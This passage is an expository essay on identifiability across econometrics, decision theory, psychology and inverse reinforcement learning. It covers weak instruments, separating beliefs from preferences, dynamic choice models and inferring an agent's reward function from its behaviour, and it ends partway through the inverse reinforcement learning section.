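Ordinary large-sample theory holds the strength of the instrument fixed and lets the sample grow. Any instrument with a nonzero effect then eventually becomes strong, so the theory doesn't describe samples in which it is still weak. Staiger and Stock (1997), in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, let the instrument's effect shrink as the sample grows. In Lewbel's notation, the effect is b/√n, where b is a constant and n is the sample size. The error in estimating the effect also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the ratio of effect to error is the same at every sample size. The shrinking effect is a mathematical device that gives better approximations for the sample at hand, not a claim that the influence of birthdays on schooling fades as the Census Bureau interviews more people.

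It also gives a rule of thumb. According to Bound and colleagues, who had an earlier version, 1/F approximates the bias of the two-stage estimate as a share of the bias in the plain comparison. An F of 10 means about a tenth of the bias remains, and Staiger and Stock suggested treating instruments as potentially weak below that level. In the models with real quarters of birth, F was 4.7, 1.6, 2.4 and 1.9, in the order of the table, so more than half of the bias may have remained in two of them. In their 1994 working paper, Staiger and Stock used more reliable methods and estimated the return to a year of school at 8% to 10%, with a typical confidence interval from 6% to 14%.

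Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, proved that the usual form of such an interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, cannot be trusted in this setting. A valid 95% confidence set must contain the true value at least 95% of the time under every candidate in the class. In the berry market, candidates with demand slopes of −1, −10 and −1,000 can all approach the same distribution of records as the effect of rain shrinks to nothing. A valid set must contain −1 at least 95% of the time under the candidates with that slope, so by continuity it must also do so at the limit. The same is true for every other downward slope, so at the limit the set must be unbounded at least 95% of the time, and almost as often when rain has a very small effect.

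The interval given by an estimate plus or minus two standard errors is always bounded, so its guaranteed coverage is zero. For any percentage above zero, some candidates make the interval contain the true slope less often than that. Dufour shows that this remains true even if we exclude the exact point where rain has no effect, or resample the data to get better standard errors.

Testing every possible slope separately does work. For a trial slope s, the observer calculates q − sp for each harvest. If s is correct, the remainder is 50 plus the demand disturbance, which is unrelated to rain. He keeps every s for which the remainder shows no significant relation to rainfall. Suppose he has 100 harvests, rainfall has variance 1, and each extra unit of rain adds 3 to supply, as before. If the estimated effects of rain happen to equal the true ones, he keeps slopes from about −1.6 to −0.6. If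 each unit of rain adds only 0.03 to supply, he keeps every slope. He would then need about 38,000 harvests to get a bounded range and a million to get one as narrow as with the stronger effect.

This is the Anderson-Rubin test, which dates from 1949. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021) recommends it over the usual t-test even when the instruments are strong, and argues that estimating returns to education needs an F of at least 50. None of the quarter-of-birth models has an F close to 50. Andrews, Stock and Sun surveyed applied work and concluded that weak instruments remain an important issue in practice.

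### What "weak" means

Econometricians and other writers use "weak" in different senses. In Dufour and Hsiao's broad sense, identification is weak whenever a parameter is hard to determine because the model is close to one in which the parameter is unidentifiable. Clifton also uses the term in this sense, for the problems caused by having only finite data.

Lewbel describes a narrower, technical sense, in which a parameter is weakly identified if the standard large-sample formulas give a poor idea of how precise its estimate is. An imprecise estimate is not enough. An observer with a thousand answers from the raffle buyer knows her acceptance rate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. He cannot tell 50% from 51%, but he can see that from the standard error, which is accurate. Econometricians therefore would not call the acceptance rate weakly identified, although the two candidates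 M and R are weakly identifiable in the broad sense. With the random quarters of birth, the standard errors described the spread of the estimates quite well, but the estimates clustered around the wrong value.

In both senses, weak identifiability depends on the sample size, but exact unidentifiability does not. Lewbel notes that a parameter can be weakly identified with a hundred observations and strongly identified with a thousand.

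Biologists who fit equations to data on cells, drugs and epidemics make a similar distinction. They call a model *structurally identifiable* if perfect, noise-free measurements would determine its parameters, and *practically identifiable* if the measurements they can actually take determine the parameters precisely enough to be useful.

An enzyme might break down a substance at a speed of Vmax × S/(K + S), where S is the concentration of the substance, Vmax is the top speed and K is the concentration at which the enzyme reaches half that speed. One candidate has Vmax = 10 and K = 100, and another has Vmax = 20 and K = 200. At a concentration of 5 they predict speeds of 0.476 and 0.488, which differ by about 2.4%. If the biologist measures only at low concentrations, with errors of 10%, she will need many measurements to separate them. At a concentration of 200 the predicted speeds are 6.7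 and 10, and a few measurements are enough. The model is structurally identifiable, and her practical difficulty came from the concentrations she chose.

Now suppose her sensor reports brightness, which is an unknown multiple c of the speed. Then c = 1 with Vmax = 20 gives the same brightness as c = 2 with Vmax = 10 at every concentration, however carefully she measures. This failure is structural, so she has to calibrate the sensor or measure something else.

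A common check is to fix one parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and plot the quality of the best fit. A perfectly flat plot suggests a structural failure of identifiability, and one that peaks but falls too slowly to rule out distant values suggests a practical failure. With finite data, the two plots can look much alike. According to Lewbel, the econometrician Denis Sargan conjectured in 1983 that the behaviour of an almost unidentifiable model in a finite sample is hard to distinguish from that of an unidentifiable one.

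### Why study the exact case

Theorists have good reasons to write so much about exact equality, even if almost every real difficulty is a matter of degree. Clifton acknowledges that finite data make weak identifiability the more general problem, but then concentrates on "the extreme case" without giving a reason.

Exact equivalence marks the limit of what inference can achieve. Dufour and Hsiao describe the study of identifiability as exploring this limit, a task that logically comes before estimation or testing. To decide whether candidates M and R are too close to tell apart, the observer must know how many answers he can collect, how often she makes mistakes and how sure he needs to be. He can see that (0.5, 40) and (0.25, 80) are equivalent without knowing any of this.

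More data can help when a model is weakly identifiable, but not when it is exactly unidentifiable. An investigator who mistakes the second problem for the first may keep enlarging her sample when no sample size would let her answer her question.

Checking predictions will not alert her to the mistake. Researchers often test a model on held-out data, but the two markets with the same price record would pass or fail any such test together, even though demand is three times as responsive in one as in the other. Testing works only somewhat better in weak cases. If the true acceptance rate is 51%, a forecaster who uses 50% loses only 0.0002 per answer in average log score. A short test would miss that loss, but a long enough one would reveal it.

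Finally, anything proved impossible with unlimited data is also impossible with a smaller sample. Someone with an endless record could discard all but the first hundred observations, so any method that works with a hundred observations would also work with the endless record. Dufour's continuity argument extends the impossibility to candidates close to the exact case.

But even if a question could be answered with unlimited data, an investigator may not be able to answer it with the data she has.

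### Knife edges

In some models, the slightest change to the candidates removes exact equality. In the household spending example, with correlated normal errors in the records, the slope is unidentifiable if true income is exactly normal but identifiable if it is skewed at all. Econometricians call a model *generically identifiable* if the unidentifiable candidates make up a zero share of the class, so that a candidate drawn at random would almost certainly be identifiable. Lewbel classes Reiersøl's original result on measurement error as generic in this sense. One could fairly ask why anybody should worry about a case that has probability zero.

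Even an identifiable parameter may be very hard to estimate. Suppose the third central moment of true income is 5, instead of 500 as in the earlier example, and recorded income still has a variance of 100. The slope is identifiable, but the economist needs around 24 million households to bring the standard error of her estimate of that moment down to a tenth of its value. With a moment of 500, she needs only a few thousand. *Some Properties of Tests for Possibly Unidentified Parameters* proves more generally that no test of a weakly identified parameter is uniformly consistent. In the berry market, this means that no single number of harvests is enough to distinguish a slope of −1 from a slope of −10 under every candidate, because the effect of rain can be arbitrarily close to zero.

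*Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) distinguishes two degrees of failure. If every alternative is indistinguishable from the hypothesis under test, no test can reject the hypothesis more often when it is false than when it is true. A weaker condition, that the parameter is nearly unidentified, is enough to rule out bounded confidence sets. A model can therefore be formally identifiable and still give an investigator no reliable bounded interval for the parameter.

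The objection is right about the word "identifiable". An investigator who has proved her model identifiable should then calculate how far apart its candidates are for the data she expects to have, measured by divergence or by the number of observations needed to tell them apart.

This argument is weaker against the study of unidentifiable models, because many exact equalities do not depend on special parameter values. If the raffle buyer's p and v are drawn at random, infinitely many other pairs still predict the same behaviour. The enzyme sensor with its unknown multiple is another example. Where the equality does hold only at a special value, as when rain has no effect on price, Dufour's theorem shows why that value still matters for nearby candidates.

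The reply holds only if real buyers follow the raffle model exactly, and they may not. Perhaps a woman who values the prize at 80 dollars thinks a little harder about each ticket than one who values it at 40, and so makes slightly fewer mistakes. Their answers would then differ, and the exact equivalence would be a product of the observer's simplification. Dufour and Hsiao acknowledge that identification is a property of the model but not necessarily of the real world. This changes little for the raffle in practice, because an observer who tried to learn p from such a small difference in mistakes would depend entirely on having the right theory of those mistakes.

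### Whether a prior solves the problem

The other objection, from Lindley, is that a Bayesian with a proper prior always gets an answer, whether or not the model is identifiable. Dufour and Hsiao counter it with a 1975 reply by Joseph Kadane, who argues that an experiment informs us about a parameter only if it changes our opinion of it. This requires the parameter to be identified in the ordinary sense, which depends on the likelihood and not on the prior.

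Kadane's reply is slightly too strong. The raffle observer changed his mind about p after seeing a refusal, because his prior connected p with the highest price she would pay. So some Bayesians use a looser definition, which Lewbel describes, in which a parameter is *Bayes identified* if its posterior differs at all from its prior. Parameters that the data confine to a range usually meet this definition. Two economists who start with opposite views of household spending will both conclude that the slope is between 0.6 and 0.8, but they can disagree forever about where in that range it lies.

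Such disagreements are permanent in the exact case but not in the weak one, for Bayesians as for anyone else. In the example of the buyer who accepts 60% of the time, an observer who starts with odds of 1 to 9 on the true rate needs about 255 answers to reach 19 to 1, and one who starts with odds of 1 to 999 needs about 489. If the two candidates are equivalent, no number of answers can offset a difference in the starting odds.

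Lindley's position is easiest to defend when someone has to act. Suppose two sellers want to sell the buyer the raffle prize itself, which is of no use to either of them, and both know that she is either (0.5, 40) or (0.25, 80). She will certainly accept a price of 40 dollars, but will accept 80 only if she is (0.25, 80). One seller thinks the probability of that is 60%, so he asks for 80 and expects to get 48. The other thinks it is 40%, so he asks for 40, because asking for 80 would bring him an expected 32. Both sellers calculated correctly without an identifiable model.

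But each seller can also use the same calculation to work out what further information is worth. If the first seller could find out which buyer he faces, he would charge her what the prize is worth to her and expect 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 dollars. He should therefore pay up to 16 dollars for an announcement that she would believe, followed by one ticket quote at 30 dollars, but nothing for another thousand ticket quotes without the announcement.

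## Beliefs and preferences behind observed choices, 1938 to 2004

Neither seller could tell from the tickets the buyer bought how much the raffle prize was worth to her. Economists have studied what choices reveal since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what people buy rather than on the pleasure they get from it. This approach became known as *revealed preference*. If a shopper buys four apples and two pears when she could have afforded three of each, she reveals that she prefers the four apples and two pears. An economist can then predict that she won't buy three of each on another day when she can afford either basket.

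In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) admires the simplicity of this idea but calls it more a thought experiment than a practical proposal, because researchers rarely observe one person's choices at many different prices and incomes. Even a complete record of such choices would not by itself separate the person's beliefs from their preferences.

### Rankings and sizes

Economists represent a ranking by a *utility function*, which gives each option a number so that the person always picks the available option with the highest number. Suppose the shopper picks tea over coffee and coffee over water. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. The economist cannot tell from these choices whether she likes tea much more than coffee or only slightly more.

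Choices between gambles reveal more, if she knows the odds and maximises expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Say she is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. The utility of coffee must then lie 70% of the way from water to tea. The economist can set the utilities of water, coffee and tea at 0, 0.7 and 1, or at 10, 13.5 and 15.

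The zero and the unit of this scale are normalisations, like those of a thermometer. They do not affect predictions of her choices, because every permitted scale gives the same predictions. But if the economist also sets water at 0 and tea at 1 for another shopper, and concludes that a tea shortage would hurt both equally, that conclusion comes from the scale, not from either shopper's choices.

### Betting on rain

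In the tea example, the economist knew the odds that the shopper had in mind. Usually he has to infer those too. Suppose a stallholder is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains tomorrow and winning a dollar if it stays dry. The obvious explanation is that she thinks rain has a 50% chance, but she may instead think it has a 25% chance and need money more on wet days, when she sells nothing.

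| | Utility of x dollars if it rains | Utility of x dollars if it stays dry | Expected utility of 30 dollars if it rains | Expected utility of 20 dollars if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks rain has a 50% chance | x | x | 15 | 10 |
| She thinks rain has a 25% chance | 2x | ⅔x | 15 | 10 |

The two candidates give every bet on the weather the same expected utility, so she makes the same choices under both. The same trick works with any number of states of the world. Let p(s) be her probability for state s and u(s, x) the utility of prize x in that state. Pick any other positive probabilities q(s) and set

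u\*(s, x) = p(s) u(s, x) / q(s).

Then q(s) u\*(s, x) equals p(s) u(s, x) in every state, so the expected utilities are unchanged. Her bets are therefore consistent with any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage used axioms to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices. One axiom requires her to rank prizes in the same order in every state. Another requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she would rather bet on. Both candidates for the stallholder satisfy these two axioms, since she always prefers more money and is indifferent between betting on rain and on dry weather at any stake. Savage gets a unique probability because he also represents her choices by a utility that depends on the prize but not on the state, a convention that rules out the 25% candidate.

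In a 1971 letter to Savage, Robert Aumann objected to Savage's convention that a prize is worth the same to a person whatever else happens. He gave the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Money would mean little to the man if she died, so he might rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thought the two equally likely to pay out. An observer using Savage's convention would conclude that he considers her survival more likely than not.

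A defender of Savage can describe the prizes more fully, so that "100 dollars as a widower" and "100 dollars with his wife alive" count as different prizes. But Savage's theory requires the man to rank acts that deliver any prize in any state, including an act that gives him "100 dollars as a widower" in the state where his wife survives. Nobody can offer him that act, so no actual choice can reveal how he ranks it.

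One might reply that a person's probability is only a convenient summary of her bets, so there is no hidden fact to get wrong. This view can be taken surprisingly far. Suppose the stallholder sees that her barometer has fallen, as it does before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. By Bayes' rule, her probability of rain rises from 50% to 80% under one candidate and from 25% to 57% under the other. Yet under both she now treats a dollar in the rain as worth four dollars in the dry, so her bets still do not distinguish the two.

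If a forecaster she trusts tells her that the chance of rain is 50%, the 50% candidate predicts no change in her bets, while the 25% candidate predicts that she will now give up three dollars if it stays dry for one if it rains. The raffle buyers' choices also diverged after the announcement. Which candidate is correct also matters to anyone who wants to use her opinion of the weather. Manski quotes the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who wrote in 1974 that people bet on a team because they believe it is likely to win, and do not infer the belief from the bet.

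### Offers in the ultimatum game

In practice, beliefs and preferences are hard to separate even if the value of money is the same in every state, because researchers see only a few of the choices that Savage's theory requires. Manski illustrates this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that proposers care about fairness.

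But a selfish proposer will also offer half if he expects the responder to reject less. Manski considers two kinds of proposer, one who maximises his own payoff and one who maximises the product of the two payoffs, and gives each of them three possible beliefs. With 12 dollars to divide, they make these offers:

| Believed chance that the responder accepts | Offer if he cares only about his own payoff | Offer if he cares about the product |
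|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for 6 dollars | 3 | 6 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for 6 dollars | 6 | 6 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for 12 dollars | 6 | 8 |

Four of the six types offer half, which is 6 dollars. An offer of 3 or 8 dollars would identify the proposer's type within this small class, but an experimenter who sees the common offer of 6 cannot even tell whether the proposer is selfish. The experimenter could find out by requiring the responder to accept any offer. A selfish proposer would then offer nothing, while an unselfish one would still offer 6.

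### Choices with later consequences

Many choices, such as whether to stay at school or when to retire, affect what a person can do later. Economists describe them with *dynamic discrete choice models*, in which a person picks one option from a short list in each period. She weighs the utility of each option now against the future it leads to. The *discount factor* β is the weight she gives today to a unit of utility in the next period. The models also contain *shocks*, temporary influences on her tastes that she observes but the economist does not.

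John Rust showed in 1994 that such models are generally unidentifiable. Let u(x, d) be the utility of option d in situation x, and let f be any function of the situation. Then replacing u(x, d) by

u(x, d) + f(x) − β E[f(x′) | x, d],

where x′ is the next situation and E denotes the average over what it might be, leaves every choice unchanged. The added f(x) is the same for every option in situation x, so it does not affect the comparison there. It does change how attractive x looks from earlier situations, but the last term cancels that exactly.

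Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed exactly what an economist must assume to recover people's utilities from their choices. They assume that people know the true probabilities of what will happen next, so the economist does not have to infer beliefs. He must still use information from outside the data to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the utility of one reference option in every period and situation. The choices then determine all the other utilities uniquely. If he fixes these three things differently, he can always find other utilities that fit the choices just as well.

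The reference option is usually an *outside option* such as staying at home, and economists often set its utility to zero in all circumstances. This is harmless in a single-period model, because only differences between options affect the choice, but in a dynamic model it restricts the preferences that people are assumed to have.

Suppose people decide in each of two years whether to take a factory job or stay at home. Everyone is healthy in the first year, and half take the job. Those who take it have a 50% chance of being ill in the second year, while those who stay at home remain healthy. In the second year, half of the healthy people and half of the ill people take the job. An economist assumes that random shocks to the job's value relative to staying at home follow a logistic distribution. If the job is worth d more than staying at home before these shocks, a share 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) takes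 it. At least three explanations fit these choices.

| | Discount factor | First-year utility of the job | Second-year utility of either option when ill | Share taking the job with a first-year bonus worth 0.5 | Share taking the job if it carries no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness makes no difference | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 62% | 50% |
| People dislike illness and look ahead | 0.9 | 0.9 | −2 | 62% | 71% |
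| People dislike illness but ignore the future | 0 | 0 | −2 | 62% | 50% |

(Staying at home in the first year, and either option when healthy in the second, have utility 0 throughout. The last two columns are forecasts for the first year.)

In the middle row, a 50% chance of losing 2 units next year is equivalent to losing 0.9 units today, after discounting. The job must therefore be 0.9 units more attractive in itself for half of the people to take it. The middle row is Rust's transformation of the top row, with f equal to −2 when a person is ill and 0 otherwise.

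An economist who sets the utility of staying at home to zero in every situation has unknowingly chosen the top row, which assumes that being ill at home is no worse than being healthy at home. This does no harm if he wants to forecast the effect of a bonus, because all three candidates predict 62%. But if the factory installs machine guards that remove the risk of illness, he will forecast that nobody new takes the job, whereas the candidate in the middle row predicts that the share who take it rises from 50% to 71%.

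The ambiguity about the discount factor is just as serious. Magnac and Thesmar note that earlier work had shown that any dynamic model has an observationally equivalent static one, in which the discount factor is zero. People who weigh the risk and accept it can therefore behave the same way as people who never think about it.

Magnac and Thesmar also found that two common assumptions do not help. One is that there is a last period, and the other is that one option, such as retirement, is irreversible. In the factory example, everyone knows that the second year is the last, yet all three candidates remain. Once the discount factor and the shock distribution are fixed, the data do determine the value of taking the job now and staying at home next year, compared with staying at home in both years. This value is 0 in both the top and middle rows, although the utility of the job itself differs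 between them.

The economist can identify the discount factor by finding two groups that share this value but have different later prospects. Suppose one group of workers will get a raise in the second year if they take the job in both years, and another group will not. Among those who took the job in the first year, 80% of the group with the raise take it again, compared with 50% of the other group. With logistic shocks, the value of having the choice in the second year, relative to staying at home, is minus the logarithm of the share who stay at home. The raise therefore adds −ln 0.2 + ln 0.5, or about 0.92, to the value of the second year.

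If 70% of the group with the raise take the job in the first year, compared with 50% of the others, the prospect of the raise must have added ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the value of the job at that point. The discount factor is then 0.85/0.92, which is also about 0.92. This calculation is valid only if both groups know whether they will get the raise, the groups are alike in every other relevant way, and the difference between the shocks follows a logistic distribution. If that difference were standard normal, a share of 70% would correspond to an advantage of 0.52 instead of 0.85.

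All this assumes that people differ only in temporary ways. Magnac and Thesmar show that if some people have a lasting taste for work that the economist cannot observe, the data leave even more of the model undetermined. The economist then needs further assumptions about how that taste enters utility and when it stops mattering.

### Pictures and descriptions in the mind

Psychologists met a similar difficulty in the 1970s, when they disagreed about how the mind stores mental images. Some thought it stores them in a form like a picture, while others thought it stores them as *propositions*, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "the knight is next to the king". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no experiment on behaviour could settle the question.

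His reason was that a form of storage predicts nothing until the theorist adds the processes that use it. He distinguished three of these. An encoding process E turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a transformation T turns one representation into another, and a decoding process D turns a representation into a response. Now take a rival form of storage, and suppose that a function f translates each picture into its own description and that some computation can reverse the translation. The rival theory can then use the processes

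E\* = f E, T\* = f T f⁻¹, D\* = D f⁻¹.

The operations apply from right to left, so the rival's response to a stimulus S is

D\* T\* E\*(S) = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S) = D T E(S).

Each translation cancels, and both theories predict the same response to every stimulus.

Anderson applied this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. A picture theorist can suppose that people turn a mental picture of the letter upright in small steps, while a proposition theorist can suppose that they store a list of the letter's lines and the angle of its axis, and change the angle in small steps. If each step is 10 degrees, both theories predict six steps for a letter tilted by 60 degrees and twelve for one tilted by 120 degrees. If the steps are also equally fast, both predict the same reaction times.

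Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusion. He alleged several fallacies, including the belief that a reversible function relates the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively. This is a good objection to some uses of the theorem. If a list records that the knight is to the left of the king but not how far, nobody can reconstruct the picture from it, and a task that depends on distance could tell the theories apart. But the theorem applies only when the rival preserves every distinction that the original makes, so it already excludes such cases. The reply therefore limits how many real theories the theorem covers, but does not refute it for the rest.

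Timing is a more promising way to separate them. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses how evidence about the states between input and output might favour one of several theories that predict the same behaviour, and reports that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn considered "relative complexity evidence" the main kind. But using the time a task takes as evidence of its complexity requires an assumption about how long each mental step takes. Anderson's construction also matches the times, if the rival can carry out its translations fast enough. He defended this assumption by arguing that too little was known about the brain to rule it out. He accepted that physiological data might one day decide the matter, and that simplicity might narrow the choice. Later work on inferring rewards from behaviour found the same kind of trade-off between a reward function and a planner.

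### Asking people what they expect

Economists usually dealt with unknown beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the true probabilities of the events they face. Manski considered this implausible in many settings. Labour economists with large datasets disagree about how much schooling raises pay, so it is hard to see how teenagers could know. Manski also used a simple model of schooling to show that if young people ignore their own ability when predicting their earnings, an economist who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

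Manski's alternative is to ask people for their probabilities. He found little evidence to support economists' long-standing distrust of such questions, which rested on the principle that one should believe what people do, not what they say. In the 1990s several large surveys began to include questions about the "percent chance" of events such as losing a job. People answered these as willingly as ordinary attitude questions, and they used the whole scale from 0 to 100, mostly rounding to the nearest 5.

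Percentages give more information than the usual verbal answers. Suppose that 60% of voters say they are more likely to vote for Al Gore than for George W. Bush, and that all voters will choose one or the other. Each of the 60% could have a 50% to 100% chance of voting for Gore, and each of the others could have a 0% to 50% chance. Gore's expected share is therefore only partially identifiable, between 30% and 80%. If every voter had accurately stated their percentage chance of voting for Gore, the average would be his expected share.

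An observer inferring preferences can use a reported belief in place of one of the unknowns. If the raffle buyer will pay up to 20 dollars and says that her chance of winning is 25%, the prize must be worth 80 dollars to her. Her belief does not have to be correct. Manski requires only that reports "faithfully describe persons' perceptions". But if she acts on a belief of 25% and reports 50%, the observer will calculate 40 dollars, and he cannot detect the error from her ticket purchases.

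Checks against later events give mixed results, and they test whether people's stated expectations were accurate, not whether people really held them. In 1994, men in a national American survey gave themselves on average a 15% chance of having no health insurance a year later, and 15% of the men in the 1995 sample had none. The same men put their chance of being burgled at 16%, but only 5% of the later sample had been. American teenagers of 15 and 16 gave an average chance of 20% that they would die before the age of 20, when the historical rate was 0.4%. They may really have been that afraid, in which case their answers are what an economist needs to explain their behaviour, or they may have answered carelessly, and comparing their answers with the death rate does not show which.

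Some evidence suggests that the answers are more than noise. Interviewers asked people about the chance that an investment in shares would gain value, then asked them again six months later. A person whose first answer was 10 points higher than another's gave a second answer about 4 points higher on average.

Experimenters sometimes pay for accuracy to encourage honest answers. They might pay the stallholder 100 dollars minus 100 times the squared difference between her stated probability of rain and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for dry. Someone who maximises expected utility and values every dollar equally does best to state her true belief. But the payment is a bet on the weather. If she believes that rain has a 25% chance and values money three times as much on wet days, her best answer is 50%, the same as if she believed rain had a 50% chance and valued money equally on wet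 and dry days. The unpaid question can distinguish these two explanations because it is not a bet, but the observer then has to trust her to answer honestly without a reward.

An, Hu and Xiao (2018) show how to recover both subjective expectations and preferences from observed choices in dynamic models, without using surveys or assuming rational expectations. This is consistent with Magnac and Thesmar's result that their models are unidentifiable even when the economist knows what people expect. Treating expectations as unknown increases the number of possible explanations for the same choices, so An, Hu and Xiao must rely on other restrictions on the model.

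Survey answers do not remove the need for restrictions either. Each respondent usually makes only one or a few of the relevant choices, so the economist still has to make assumptions about how preferences vary across the population, which Manski calls untestable. A reported 50% may mean "I have no idea", so he suggests letting people answer with a range. Surveys also record only the beliefs people hold at the time. If a city publishes its true burglary rate, an economist forecasting lock sales has to know how much residents will revise their beliefs about the risk, and Manski thought little was known about how people make such revisions.

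## Rewards behind observed behaviour, 1998 to 2019

Manski's remedy for unknown beliefs was to ask people what they expect. A psychologist can't ask a mouse what it wants, and has to infer its goals from its behaviour. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the general problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, now known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, a numerical score for states and actions, and the computer looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

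Engineers also had a practical use for inferring rewards from behaviour. A driver may find it hard to describe how she weighs speed against comfort, but she can easily demonstrate it. If an engineer can recover her reward function, he can apply it on roads where she has never driven.

### Rewards, environments and policies

The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions don't affect the probability of the next state. Researchers often call everything except the reward function the *environment*. Economists' dynamic discrete choice models have much the same structure, with utilities in place of rewards.

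An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. The value of its policy is the average of this sum. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state.

Suppose a mouse lives in a maze with three chambers, one with cheese, one with water and one empty. Every minute the mouse can move to any chamber or stay where it is, and it always goes to the cheese and stays there. What rewards would make this behaviour optimal?

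Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, answered the question for any environment with finitely many states. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the rewards of all the states, P_a is the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a, P_π is the corresponding table when it follows the policy π, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under π. The inequality therefore means that in every state, following π is at least as good as taking action a once and then returning to π.

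For the mouse, this means that the cheese must have at least as high a reward as both the water and the empty chamber. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 for the cheese, the water and the empty chamber meet this condition, and so do 1, 0.9 and 0. Three equal rewards also meet it, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal in every environment.

Ng and Russell called this abundance of solutions *degeneracy*. They suggested choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this gives the cheese a reward of 1 and the other two chambers a reward of 0. This answer is unique, but nothing the mouse did is evidence that water is worthless to it. A psychologist who relied on this answer would expect the mouse to be indifferent between water and an empty chamber once the cheese ran out.

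*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that the well-known example of a constant reward gives the false impression that rewards are always unidentifiable. Some models assume that an agent chooses more randomly when its options are closer in value. Under such a model, a mouse with constant rewards would wander at random, so an observer who sees it go to the cheese every time can rule out constant rewards.

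### Choosing the maze

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still assumed optimal behaviour. They divided the ambiguity into two kinds and asked how much of it an experimenter could remove by changing the environment.

*Representational unidentifiability* remains in every environment, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which policies are optimal. Similarly, changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale did not change the shopper's choices in the tea example. To deal with this, Amin and Singh rescale every reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

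Amin and Singh also class the ambiguity from a constant reward as representational, because no series of experiments can rule out a constant reward for an optimal agent. Every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, so the agent may act exactly like one with a different reward. They therefore require an algorithm to find the right answer only when the true reward is not constant.

They call this kind of ambiguity superficial, which is reasonable for predicting one mouse but not for comparing how much two mice enjoy cheese.

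*Experimental unidentifiability* arises because an environment does not test some of the differences between reward functions. The original maze, for example, does not test the value of water relative to cheese and nothing, but the experimenter can find it by rebuilding the maze.

First she closes the cheese chamber and sees that the mouse prefers water to nothing. On the rescaled list, cheese is 1, nothing is 0 and water is some number x in between. She then builds a fork whose left corridor leads to the water, where the mouse stays for the rest of the day. The right corridor has a trapdoor that drops the mouse into the cheese chamber with probability q and into the empty one otherwise, again for the rest of the day. An optimal mouse that knows q goes right if q is greater than x and left if q is less than x.

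The experimenter starts with q at 0.5. If the mouse goes left, x is at least 0.5, so she tries 0.75 next. Each choice halves the range, and after ten choices she knows x to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove more generally that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions needs only a logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward function as fully as possible. If she can choose only from a limited list of mazes, picking the most informative one each time comes close to the best possible plan.

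In 2017 Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a version of the problem without deliberate experiments. A machine acts for a person in a series of tasks. Each time it surprises her by acting worse than she would have, she demonstrates what she wanted. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low.

The experimenter can use the fork to find x only if the mouse chooses well. Suppose that x is 0.4, but the mouse acts as if the trapdoor were half as likely to lead to cheese as it really is. It then goes right only when q is above 0.8, and the experimenter concludes that x is 0.8. Running more trials makes her estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

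### Planners

People also make systematic mistakes. Most researchers had assumed that people choose optimally or *noisily optimally*, meaning they choose better options more often but sometimes slip at random. Someone who repeats the same mistake every day does not fit either assumption well, and an observer who assumes random slips will take the mistake for a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn about a person without knowing how rational she is. They described the person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of her reasoning, biases and mistakes. Her policy is p(R). A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

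An observer who already knows the environment and a person's entire policy can predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. Even so, he cannot rule out any reward function, because for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes one step. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

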